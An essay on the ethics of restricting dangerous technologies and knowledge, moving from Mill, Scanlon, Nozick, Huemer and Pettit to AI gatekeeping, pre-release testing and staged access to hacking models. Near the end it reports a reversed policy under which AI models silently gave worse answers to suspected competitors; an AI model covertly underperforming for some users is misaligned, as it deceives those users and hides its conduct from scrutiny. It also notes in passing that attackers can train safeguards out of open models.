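A ban on a dangerous technology can wrong people even if it prevents more harm than it causes. Most of the people it restricts would never have misused the technology, so they lose something because of what others might do. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using the examples of poisons, risky activities and guns, and only some of their arguments apply to knowledge.

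### Mill on the sale of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's actions only to prevent harm to others. But he did not think a risk of harm always justified a restriction. One of his examples was the sale of poisons. He objected to limits on sales for the sake of buyers rather than shopkeepers, so his discussion is about who may have access to something dangerous.

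Mill would have let the government ban poison if people used it only for murder. But people also bought it for useful purposes, such as killing rats, and a ban would stop them too. He was wary of government efforts to prevent crime. He thought they were easier to abuse than punishment, because officials could describe almost any freedom, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier.

Mill supported labels that warned buyers a drug was poisonous. He opposed requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because that would always make poison more expensive to get for legitimate uses, and sometimes impossible. He suggested instead that sellers record each buyer's name and address, the time of the sale, the quantity and the stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would make a murderer much easier to catch without stopping honest people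 from buying poison.

A register deters people who fear punishment, but not an attacker who expects to die, and catching the culprit afterwards does little good if the attack has killed millions. It also works badly for knowledge, because someone who signs for a recipe can send copies to a thousand people who never signed. A warning label could help an attacker by showing which papers are worth reading. A government could also use a list of who has read what to find its critics.

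Mill allowed stricter treatment of people who had already shown themselves to be dangerous. He thought someone convicted of violence while drunk could be penalized just for getting drunk again. By the same reasoning, a government could bar a person convicted of planning an attack from working with dangerous viruses, while letting other scientists continue. This would not stop someone with no earlier crimes from causing a catastrophe.

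### Reasons and means

Mill gave opinions more protection than poisons, and would punish a speaker only for directly inciting a harmful act. A recipe for poison is hard to classify because it is both speech and a tool. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon’s “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”* explains how the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed to deal with such cases in 1972. He distinguished speech that gives people reasons to act from speech that gives them the means to do what they already wanted to do.

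Scanlon argued that citizens who think for themselves cannot accept the authority of a government that decides which arguments they may hear. A government therefore may not ban a pamphlet on the grounds that it might persuade readers to break the law. But it may stop an inventor from distributing simple instructions for making nerve gas at home, because the instructions help people kill without giving them any reason to.

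The MIT notes raise the question of whether this distinction is sound. A tip that one bank has poor security gives a robber both a means and a reason to choose that bank. The bird flu papers of 2012 were similar. The finding that the virus could become airborne gave governments a reason to prepare. The list of mutations was closer to a means of causing harm, although it also had protective uses. Scanlon's distinction works better for step-by-step instructions than for discoveries. It also gives citizens a strong claim to hear enough about dangerous research to judge their government's policy on it.

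### Nozick on risk

Libertarians who believe in natural rights have a particular difficulty with risk. They hold that nobody may harm a person's body or property without that person's consent, but most dangerous actions are not certain to cause harm. The American philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

If people have a right against every risk, however small, then nobody may drive, fly a plane or light a fire near anyone who has not agreed to it. Allowing risks whose expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) falls below some limit would still forbid much of ordinary life if the limit were a penny. The natural-rights tradition points to a limit that low, because it holds that even stealing a penny violates someone's rights. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one in a billion chance of killing someone already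 has an expected harm of one cent.

The opposite view, that people have no right not to be put at risk, is just as hard to accept, because it would let a man play Russian roulette on a stranger so long as the gun did not fire. Nozick thought people could stop him in self-defence, but found no principled way to say how large a risk must be before it violates someone's rights.

A thousand activities that are each too safe to worry anyone could also be dangerous together. Nozick noted that society might allow mining or trains but forbid a game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers to be equally risky, because it values trains more. But without a government, nobody has the authority to decide which activities are worth their risks.

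He considered three ways to treat a risky action:

- People may forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results.
- People may allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is actually harmed.
- People may allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

Compensating people after they are harmed is the easiest approach to organise, but it does not deal with fear. Nozick imagined someone announcing that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did. You would probably spend the month worrying, even if you thought $2,000 was fair. Other people would worry about similar attacks, and nobody would compensate them for that worry. He concluded that society could prohibit acts that cause this kind of general fear.

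But a prohibition can be unfair to harmless people. Nozick's example was an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would not have to compensate the roulette player, or a manufacturer who could no longer use one dangerous process but had other profitable ones.

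This principle of compensation also limits which bans are allowed. Suppose a ban stops a thousand people from driving, each of whom then needs $8,000 a year for taxis. If the ban makes a million others safer and each values the added safety at $5 a year, they gain $5 million but owe $8 million, so the ban should not go ahead. If each values it at $10, they can pay the $8 million and still be better off.

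### Compensation when nobody would survive

Nobody can compensate the victims if an attack kills everyone. Nozick suggested that people could sell in advance the right to any compensation for their deaths, but the company that bought those rights would have to survive to collect. He also recognised that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule allowing it "with compensation" in effect forbids it.

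In theory, a publisher could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose publishing a recipe creates a one in a million chance of killing everyone, and each person would want $10 to accept this. The publisher would have to pay 8 billion people $80 billion, which almost nobody could afford.

Compensating the people whom a ban restricts is more practical, because those who would pay and those who would be paid are all still alive. A government that closed a line of virus research could fund the scientists to study something else, but it could not identify the patients who would have benefited from a discovery that nobody made. The scientists might not qualify for compensation, since a virologist who can switch to another project resembles Nozick's manufacturer. His principle gives more protection to ordinary people who lose something that nearly everyone else uses.

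Nozick also did not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the principle justifies a ban, and he admitted that he had left the principle "somewhat fuzzy". Other libertarians reject the larger argument it supports, that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this larger argument fails at every step.

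Elsewhere in his book, Nozick imagined a country about to use a device with a 20 percent chance of conquering its neighbour. The neighbour may attack first, because the harm needs no further decision. But if the country is only building up its army, the neighbour may not attack, even if there is also a 20 percent chance that the country will later choose to invade. On this view, others may not forbid a student to learn how to make a dangerous virus, because any harm depends on a later decision to misuse the knowledge.

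Nozick accepted that a country that waited might become too weak to defend itself. That risk is much harder to accept when the later decision could kill everyone. He was less sure about people who help others do wrong. A principle protecting every act that is harmless in itself would allow someone to publish the plans of banks' alarm systems, and he left open whether society could ban acts whose only purpose was to help criminals. But he denied that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out, so a publisher would not be innocent just because the robber was fully guilty.

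### Huemer and McMahan on guns

In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer (2003) applies similar ideas to firearms. He presumes that people may do as they like unless there is a good reason to stop them, and observes that the law does not normally forbid things that only make it easier to do wrong. He concludes that people have a right to own guns, though strong enough reasons can override it.

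To argue for how strong those reasons must be, Huemer imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for a gun, but an accomplice grabs it, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer considers the accomplice's act comparable to murder. He argues that a gun ban does much the same to people who would have used a gun to save themselves.

Most people think that a judge must not convict an innocent man, even to prevent a riot that would kill several others. If a gun ban is comparable to killing the people it leaves defenceless, it cannot be justified just because it saves somewhat more lives than it takes. Suppose a ban led to 1,000 deaths and prevented 3,000. Someone who only counted lives would support it, but Huemer probably would not, because he thinks a ban must save "many times" as many lives as it takes, though he gives no exact ratio. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*,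 he accepts that framing an innocent person would be right if it prevented a third world war.

Huemer argued that guns probably do more good than harm, partly because Americans use them in self-defence 2.5 million times a year, according to one survey. Critics answer that a few false reports could greatly inflate such estimates. If 1 percent of 200 million adults wrongly reported a defensive use, the estimate would include 2 million uses that never happened. Huemer later described the evidence as ambiguous, but he still thought a ban unjustified, because anyone who wants to override a right must show that the benefits are much larger than the harms.

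The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees. In a newspaper essay quoted in Turtle Talk's *Why Gun ‘Control’ Is Not Enough* (2012), he argued that when most citizens have guns, criminals get better weapons and become readier to use them. Having a gun may make a person safer, but people without guns become steadily more vulnerable. The same can happen with other technologies. If hacking tools spread, for example, a small shop may have to pay for better defences just to stay as safe as before.

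McMahan, in *A Challenge to Gun Rights* (2015), also argued that the right of self-defence comes from a more basic right to physical security. He gave the example of prisoners, who face an unusually high risk of attack and cannot rely on a guard being nearby, though few people think they would be safer if they all had guns. If a gun ban makes prisoners safer, he argued, it respects the right that self-defence exists to protect, and the same is true outside prison. He noted that the murder rate in local jails was about 3 per 100,000 between 2000 and 2010, compared with 4.7 in the whole country in 2011. But jails search and supervise inmates in ways that few free people would accept.

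Huemer replied with the case of a woman whose violent former husband is much stronger than she is. If neither can buy a gun, she is less safe, even if the average citizen is safer. McMahan could answer that the government does not know in advance whom a ban will harm, so the ban improves each person's chances as far as anyone can tell. Huemer thinks this ignorance is no excuse. If a sheriff picks a number plate and frames the car's owner to prevent a riot, he wrongs the owner even if he does not know who that is.

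In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), Crummett and Swenson accept Huemer's point about the woman but still think his argument probably fails. They use an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Six people are locked in suitcases, five on a railway track and one on a bridge above it. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop a runaway trolley from killing the other five. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, and anyone who cared about each of them would push.

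Crummett and Swenson conclude that a gun ban can be fair if it raises each person's expected safety, given what the government knows. If the government can identify people in special danger, such as the woman, it should make exceptions for them where possible. They do not claim that gun bans save lives. Huemer's number-plate example is still a problem for their view, because framing an unknown driver could also improve everyone's chances, and few people would approve of that.

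Some libertarians defend gun ownership without appealing to self-defence. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Rights Theory* argues that owning a gun is not wrong in itself, so most owners have done nothing that would justify coercing them. Buchanan and Stell reply in *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment* that whether governments should ban guns does not depend on whether people have a moral right to own them. For example, a ban could be unwise even if it violated nobody's rights.

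### Do these arguments apply to knowledge?

Huemer's strongest argument applies only to knowledge that people can use to protect themselves. A government that kept citizens from learning about encryption or a vaccine would resemble the accomplice in his example who takes the victim's gun. Instructions for making a lethal virus protect hardly anyone, so an argument for publishing them has to rely on the general presumption of liberty or on people's interest in understanding the world.

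The other difference is that a government can take back guns but not published knowledge. Australia bought and destroyed about 650,000 guns after a massacre in 1996. McMahan's argument is therefore strongest before publication, when secrecy can still keep a technique from nearly everyone. After publication, a ban mainly stops people who obey the law, which is the objection Huemer and others make to gun bans. Secrecy also leaves the knowledge with the people who already have it, so withholding a discovery may protect the public from strangers but give one laboratory or government exclusive access.

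The possible harm can be large enough to meet even Huemer's strict test. Suppose that withholding a paper delays a treatment and causes 1,000 deaths, while publishing it creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100 million people. Publishing would then cause 10,000 deaths on average, ten times as many as withholding. But if the chance of an attack is one in a million, publishing would cause 100 deaths on average, and withholding the paper would do more harm than good. Huemer does not say whether ten times is enough, and in a real case the probability could easily be uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

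### Pettit on kind masters and dangerous neighbours

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different reason to object to exclusive access. He argues that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, if anyone has the capacity to interfere in their lives "on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with slaves whose master is generally kind and leaves them alone. They suffer less than the slaves of a cruel master, but they are still unfree because he could start whipping them whenever he liked.

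In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives an example from the American colonies. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, an unpopular tax, but also declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained that a kindly boss was still a boss. On this view, the solution is to reduce the boss's power rather than improve his character.

A company that alone makes an essential drug has similar power if patients have no substitute and it could cut them off at any time. They depend on its goodwill even if it charges a low price and supplies everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state, *imperium*, from domination by private people, *dominium*. Pettit's theory covers both, so it gives anti-monopolists a reason to object to a generous monopolist and libertarians a reason to object to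 a well-meaning official.

But suppose someone publishes a way to destroy a city with household materials, and your neighbour learns it. He is friendly and never threatens anyone, but you are alive only because he chooses not to use it. His power over you is unchecked, like a kind master's power over his slaves. Giving everyone the weapon would not free them, because in a city of a million people, each resident would depend on the goodwill of 999,999 others.

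One objection is that any neighbour with a kitchen knife could kill you, and most people do not think this makes them unfree. A defender of Pettit can answer that the law controls the neighbour. He knows that the police will probably catch him, and other people can intervene before he does much more harm. Neither check gives much protection against someone who can destroy the whole city, including its police, in a single act.

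Non-domination therefore supports spreading technology in some cases and restricting it in others, depending on whose power is harder to control. A court can order a monopolist to supply customers on fair terms because it can locate the company and its assets, but perhaps nobody knows which residents have learned the dangerous recipe. This difference favours restricting the most destructive techniques, but only if someone can control the people who enforce the restrictions. Some republican theorists think known and effective rules are enough to control those in power, while others, including Pettit, think the people affected must share control.

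Some philosophers doubt that non-domination is a separate idea. They argue that security against interference is what matters, however it comes about. If they are right, a monopolist or neighbour who will almost certainly stay kind is little threat, and people have to compare probabilities again, which Pettit's theory seemed to avoid. Republicans also have to explain what is wrong with a society that controls every detail of people's reading through fair and predictable rules, since people there would have very little choice even though nobody had arbitrary power.

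### Who has to prove their case?

When nobody knows the probabilities, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Mill held that every restraint is an evil in itself, so whoever wants to impose one must show that it is necessary. Huemer applies the same rule to guns, saying that a ban is unjustified if the evidence is ambiguous. This rule protects people from officials who can always imagine a disaster. But if publishing something might kill millions, there may be no clear evidence of the danger until after they have died.

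Another possible rule is that anyone who wants to do something irreversible must first show that it is safe enough. Suppose a technique would bring $10 billion in benefits a year for ten years, but publishing it has a 5 percent chance of also leading to an attack costing $1 trillion. Publishing now is worth $50 billion on average. If a year of tests would show for certain whether the technique is dangerous, waiting is worth $85.5 billion on average, because the developers lose one year's benefits but publish only if the technique is safe.

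Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If the tests would reveal nothing, a year's delay just lowers the average value from $50 billion to $40 billion. Someone who wants to delay publication should therefore say what evidence they are waiting for.

Tyranny may also be irreversible. Suppose that creating an authority strong enough to enforce the delay brings some chance of a permanent dictatorship, which would also cost $1 trillion. If that chance is more than 3.55 percent, publishing immediately is the better choice. A rule against irreversible risks therefore does not automatically favour secrecy, because supporters of secrecy must also show that the authority they want is safe enough.

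Nozick's distinction between causing harm and making a later wrong easier raises a similar difficulty. A surveillance system, like a recipe for a weapon, may do no great harm until someone decides to abuse it. Anyone who would allow the recipe because the harm depends on that later choice needs a different reason to forbid the system. Libertarians have one, since surveillance and bans coerce people from the start and a recipe in a library does not. But that is an objection to what the system does now, and it does not show that the system's possible later abuse is worse than an attack.

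Some restrictions create a greater danger of tyranny than others. A journal that delays a paper for a year can still publish it afterwards, and scientists elsewhere can criticise the decision. A government that inspects everyone's messages to stop such papers from circulating may be much harder to remove, because it could use the inspections against people who campaign to end them. Someone who proposes the inspections should therefore need much stronger evidence than an editor who proposes the delay, even if both want to prevent the same attack.

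## Can dangerous uses be limited without creating a dangerous gatekeeper?

Some restrictions are much easier to abuse than others, so it makes sense to judge any proposal for limiting misuse both by how much misuse it would stop and by how much discretion it would give someone to decide, case by case, who may use a technology.

### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would avoid most gatekeepers by making attacks less effective. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defends "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", in which inventors speed up technologies that protect people, especially those that work without a central authority. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects easy attacks to lead to either constant danger or a protector who takes permanent control.

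He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filtered air already slows the virus, and cheap devices detect it in a room or on a person's breath. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the virus is present and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. Suppose each case would normally infect three others, filters halve that to 1.5, and people who take precautions are 60 percent less likely to pass the virus on. If 60 percent of people cooperate, each case infects 0.96 others and the outbreak shrinks. If only half cooperate, each case infects 1.05 others and the outbreak keeps growing. Defences like these don't give anyone the power to deny others access, but a small drop in cooperation can make them fail, and an attacker could choose a virus that spreads faster.

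*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the approach relies on inventors choosing to build only protective technology, and on a culture that still rewards them for it generations later. Buterin gives more weight to the objection that dangerous AI may arrive before the defences do. He suggests a way to cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI hardware would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all gave signed permission each week. The signatures would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not exempt an army or a favoured company.

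This gives the three bodies little discretion but a lot of power, because any one of them could stop the machines by refusing to sign. If each had a 2 percent yearly chance of refusing for a bad reason, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 6 percent. Requiring only two signatures would cut the risk of a bad shutdown to about 0.1 percent, but a justified shutdown would then also need two bodies to refuse. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

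*I support it only if it's open source* (Buterin, 2025) is addressed to people who fear that new technology will mostly serve the powerful. Buterin suggests that they support some radical technologies, such as life extension, on condition that the developers make them open source. Poor countries could then produce the treatments, and outsiders could look for hidden harms. He would not push ahead with weapons, superintelligent AI or experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But he doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty banning biological weapons but ran a large secret programme to make them.

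If a technology seems safe only under central control, Buterin thinks it may be best not to develop it at all. A charity can follow this advice more easily than a government that expects its rivals to go ahead. Buterin also distinguishes open knowledge from unrestricted use. Scientists could publish everything about altering the climate while laws forbade individuals to try it, because other people would notice someone redirecting a river. This approach would work less well for viruses, because people are much less likely to notice someone growing one indoors.

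In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor strengthening society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working (resilience) over limiting who can obtain powerful AI (non-proliferation). They argue that non-proliferation is impractical because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. It would also leave many applications dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

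Resilience includes rewards for people who report software flaws, early warning systems and AI tools for defenders. In biology, it also includes restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, which still requires a gatekeeper, though one who controls materials rather than ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against existing bioterrorists will also work against those who use AI. But they can fail if AI increases the number of people who try. If screening stops 95 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent with ten attempts and over 99 percent with a hundred.

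They also concede that some of their measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Cowen's complaint about weak state capacity applies here, since a government that is bad at protecting hospitals and power grids may restrict everyone's technology because it can do nothing else quickly.

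### A few suppliers who must serve everyone

Some attacks may be too fast or too deadly for resilience to be enough. Bostrom proposes that only a few supervised companies have DNA synthesis machines. Researchers could still read and publish what they liked, and would need approval only to get the physical DNA. But the companies could overcharge, turn away a competitor's scientists or copy a customer's design.

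Narechania and Sitaraman want to prevent similar abuses in AI with two old anti-monopoly tools. The first separates lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 generally barred American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so they had no freight of their own to favour. Under a similar rule, a cloud computing company could not sell AI models that compete with its customers' models. The second tool is the common carrier's duty to serve everyone equally, usually at published prices. Separation is easier to enforce, because regulators can more easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business than whether it treats its rivals fairly. But a separated company could still favour some customers over others, so the two tools work best together.

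Under such rules, a DNA company could not develop its own drugs, and it would have to fill every order that passed a common screening test. Most of its discretion would pass to whoever wrote the test. Attackers could study a public list of forbidden sequences for gaps, but if the list were secret, a researcher whose order the company refused could not tell whether it had followed the list. An independent panel with access to the list could hear appeals without publishing it.

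The arrangement could stop much misuse, but only while synthesis machines are hard to build and every country that has them takes part. The approved companies would also have a strong reason to lobby to keep newcomers out, as Stigler would expect.

Narechania and Sitaraman mention that governments could also license everyone who uses AI through a cloud or model provider, or make providers liable for what their customers do. They acknowledge that the extra work could keep new firms out. Liability could also make providers refuse harmless customers. Suppose an unusual customer would bring a provider $1,000 in profit but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage that would cost the provider $50 million. The expected cost is $5,000, so the provider turns the customer away, even though the customer would almost certainly do no harm.

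Buterin prefers to put liability mainly on users, because they decide what to do with AI and because companies then have less reason to spy on customers. He accepts that some users could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he suggests also holding the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do great harm. This would encourage owners to secure their equipment. Liability needs no licensing body, but a court can act only after the harm is done.

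### Testing before release

Governments could also test the most capable models before release, as Amodei proposed in July 2026. Critics object that established firms can afford tests more easily than newcomers. One answer is to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would do this while testing the most capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests would have to be global, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons (Anthropic).

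Good exemptions are hard to write. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin thought this threshold answered the criticism that the bill threatened open source. But he later noted that DeepSeek's V3, an open Chinese model that performed about as well as the best models of its time, cost only $6 million to train. An exemption for every start-up would have exempted Moonshot, even though its K3 model is strong. Basing the exemption on capability avoids both problems, but someone must then test each model to see if it qualifies. A short, cheap test could settle most cases.

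Identical tests could still be harder for open models to pass. The developer of a closed model that gives dangerous answers can add safeguards and try again. Safeguards do much less for an open model, because a skilled attacker can train them away. A realistic test would have to account for this, and an open model that failed might have no way to pass. Mandatory testing could then amount to a ban on the strongest open models, which Amodei says he does not want. He replies that tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he points to new training methods that may make them safer.

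The tester's power depends on who decides what counts as failing. An agency has little room for favouritism if legislators set the standard in advance, but if it can block any model it considers too risky, a president could use it against a company that has criticised him. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They fear that licensing would expand with each new model, and ask its supporters to say in advance where they would stop. Buterin adds that governments would probably exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

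### Who chose the users of Mythos?

In 2026 Anthropic used staged access, which lets a few organisations use a dangerous capability before the public does. In April it offered Mythos Preview, its hacking model, to Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and other large companies. It also gave access to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026).

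Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 companies. Citing the Wall Street Journal, The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the White House opposed this over security concerns and that officials doubted the company had enough computing power. Anthropic denied the computing shortage in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after working with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries.

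Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose its partners. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke in, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company consulted others but made the choice itself, and it announced no way for rejected organisations to appeal.

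The criteria were sensible, because repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools, and it had only about 200 partners. Kapoor and Narayanan called the programme important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies would remain badly defended. The partners' head start was also short, because GLM-5.3 soon offered everyone similar abilities.

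On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. A week earlier it had said that it had not built strong enough safeguards for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. The safeguards may have improved quickly, but Anthropic itself decided they were good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for giving more vetted users access to Mythos 5.

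Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that users receive a message when this happens. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity. Public access to the model therefore came with more monitoring.

Users cannot contest a refusal they do not know about. In mid-2026 researchers criticised an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models, and the company reversed it. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that "the decision was theirs to make". Such a policy protects a company from competitors at least as much as it protects the public from attackers.

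Anthropic could have reduced its discretion without admitting more attackers. For example, it could have told applicants why it rejected them and let an outside panel hear appeals. The panel could have applied the same security requirements but would have had no commercial reason to favor any applicant.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A private gatekeeper can also come under pressure from the state. Anthropic sought assurances that the American government would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

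Other parts of the government still wanted the company's products. By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the National Security Agency was using the model while the Pentagon opposed its maker. Anthropic later announced that the government had ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended under export control rules, although the company was offering a newer Fable model by November. It is hard to see why a dangerous supplier's most powerful product would be worth a special exception, even though agencies can sincerely disagree about a risk.

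The courts provided only partial protection. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

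A closed developer needs to be able to cut off users to stop misuse. Because it could also cut off an army, a government that depends on it has a reason to want control over it. The Pentagon could have run an open model without anyone's consent, so keeping Claude closed gave citizens some protection from their government. But that protection lasts only while the company is willing to accept the consequences of refusing, and it does little if another supplier will do the work.

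Some anti-monopolists may agree with the Pentagon that elected officials, not a company's directors, should decide how an army uses its weapons. This argument is persuasive when the company is the only supplier, because its refusal becomes a veto over public policy. When the government can buy elsewhere, a libertarian can answer that Anthropic only declined a contract, and that punishing it warns other suppliers not to do the same. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI. An official who licenses models could apply such pressure more quietly by delaying a company's next approval.

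### Several authorities instead of one

Gatekeepers have less power if outsiders can do similar work without them. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share large computers and the most advanced models. He argues that safety comes from many people finding mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. He also argues that universities can no longer study the systems that grew out of their own research. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets.

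Narechania and Sitaraman propose a "public option", such as a government-run cloud service that competes with private ones. When they wrote, Japan was building a supercomputer for this purpose. They warn that under a similar American plan, the government might simply buy computing power from the companies that already dominate the market.

Under these proposals, independent researchers could check a company's claim that a model is too dangerous to share, or safe enough to release, though neither proposal would stop an attack directly. Somebody would still have to ration time on the public computers. But a scientist whom the public body turned down could apply to a private company, and vice versa, so neither could easily end a line of research alone.

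Alex Chalmers makes a broader case for overlapping authorities in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. Some critics of AI companies want to hand control to the communities that AI affects. Chalmers objects that they have not explained which communities they mean, or how to stop a well-organised minority from dominating the meetings. He prefers the pattern that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in successfully shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. The users made the rules and lived with the results. They watched one another as they worked, and had several ways to enforce the rules in case one failed. In eastern Spain, for example, local associations divide up irrigation water, and a court that has met in Valencia every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between communities.

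Chalmers thinks professional bodies could govern much of AI in a similar way. For example, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital could refuse to buy the tools. An AI company would have to satisfy all of these instead of capturing one regulator. Chalmers admits this would not end concentration among the few laboratories that build the most advanced models. He also thinks governments must help protect those models from theft and set limits on dangerous capabilities.

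Ostrom's pattern works better for hospitals than for weapons. Farmers who take too much water suffer when their own canal runs dry, but someone who releases a virus mostly harms strangers. Professional bodies may also reject a safe tool because it threatens their members' jobs.

Several authorities are safer than one only if people cannot shop around for the most careless. Suppose five DNA companies each miss 2 percent of dangerous orders, and their mistakes are independent. An attacker who tries all five has almost a 10 percent chance of success. If two independent screeners must both approve every order, the attacker's chance on a single order falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. But if each screener wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest customers, together they refuse nearly 10 percent.

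Requiring both approvals makes sense where a single mistake could kill millions, as long as honest customers can appeal to someone other than the people who refused them. For most other technologies, approval from either gatekeeper should be enough, because a few more mistakes do limited harm and neither gatekeeper can shut anyone out alone.
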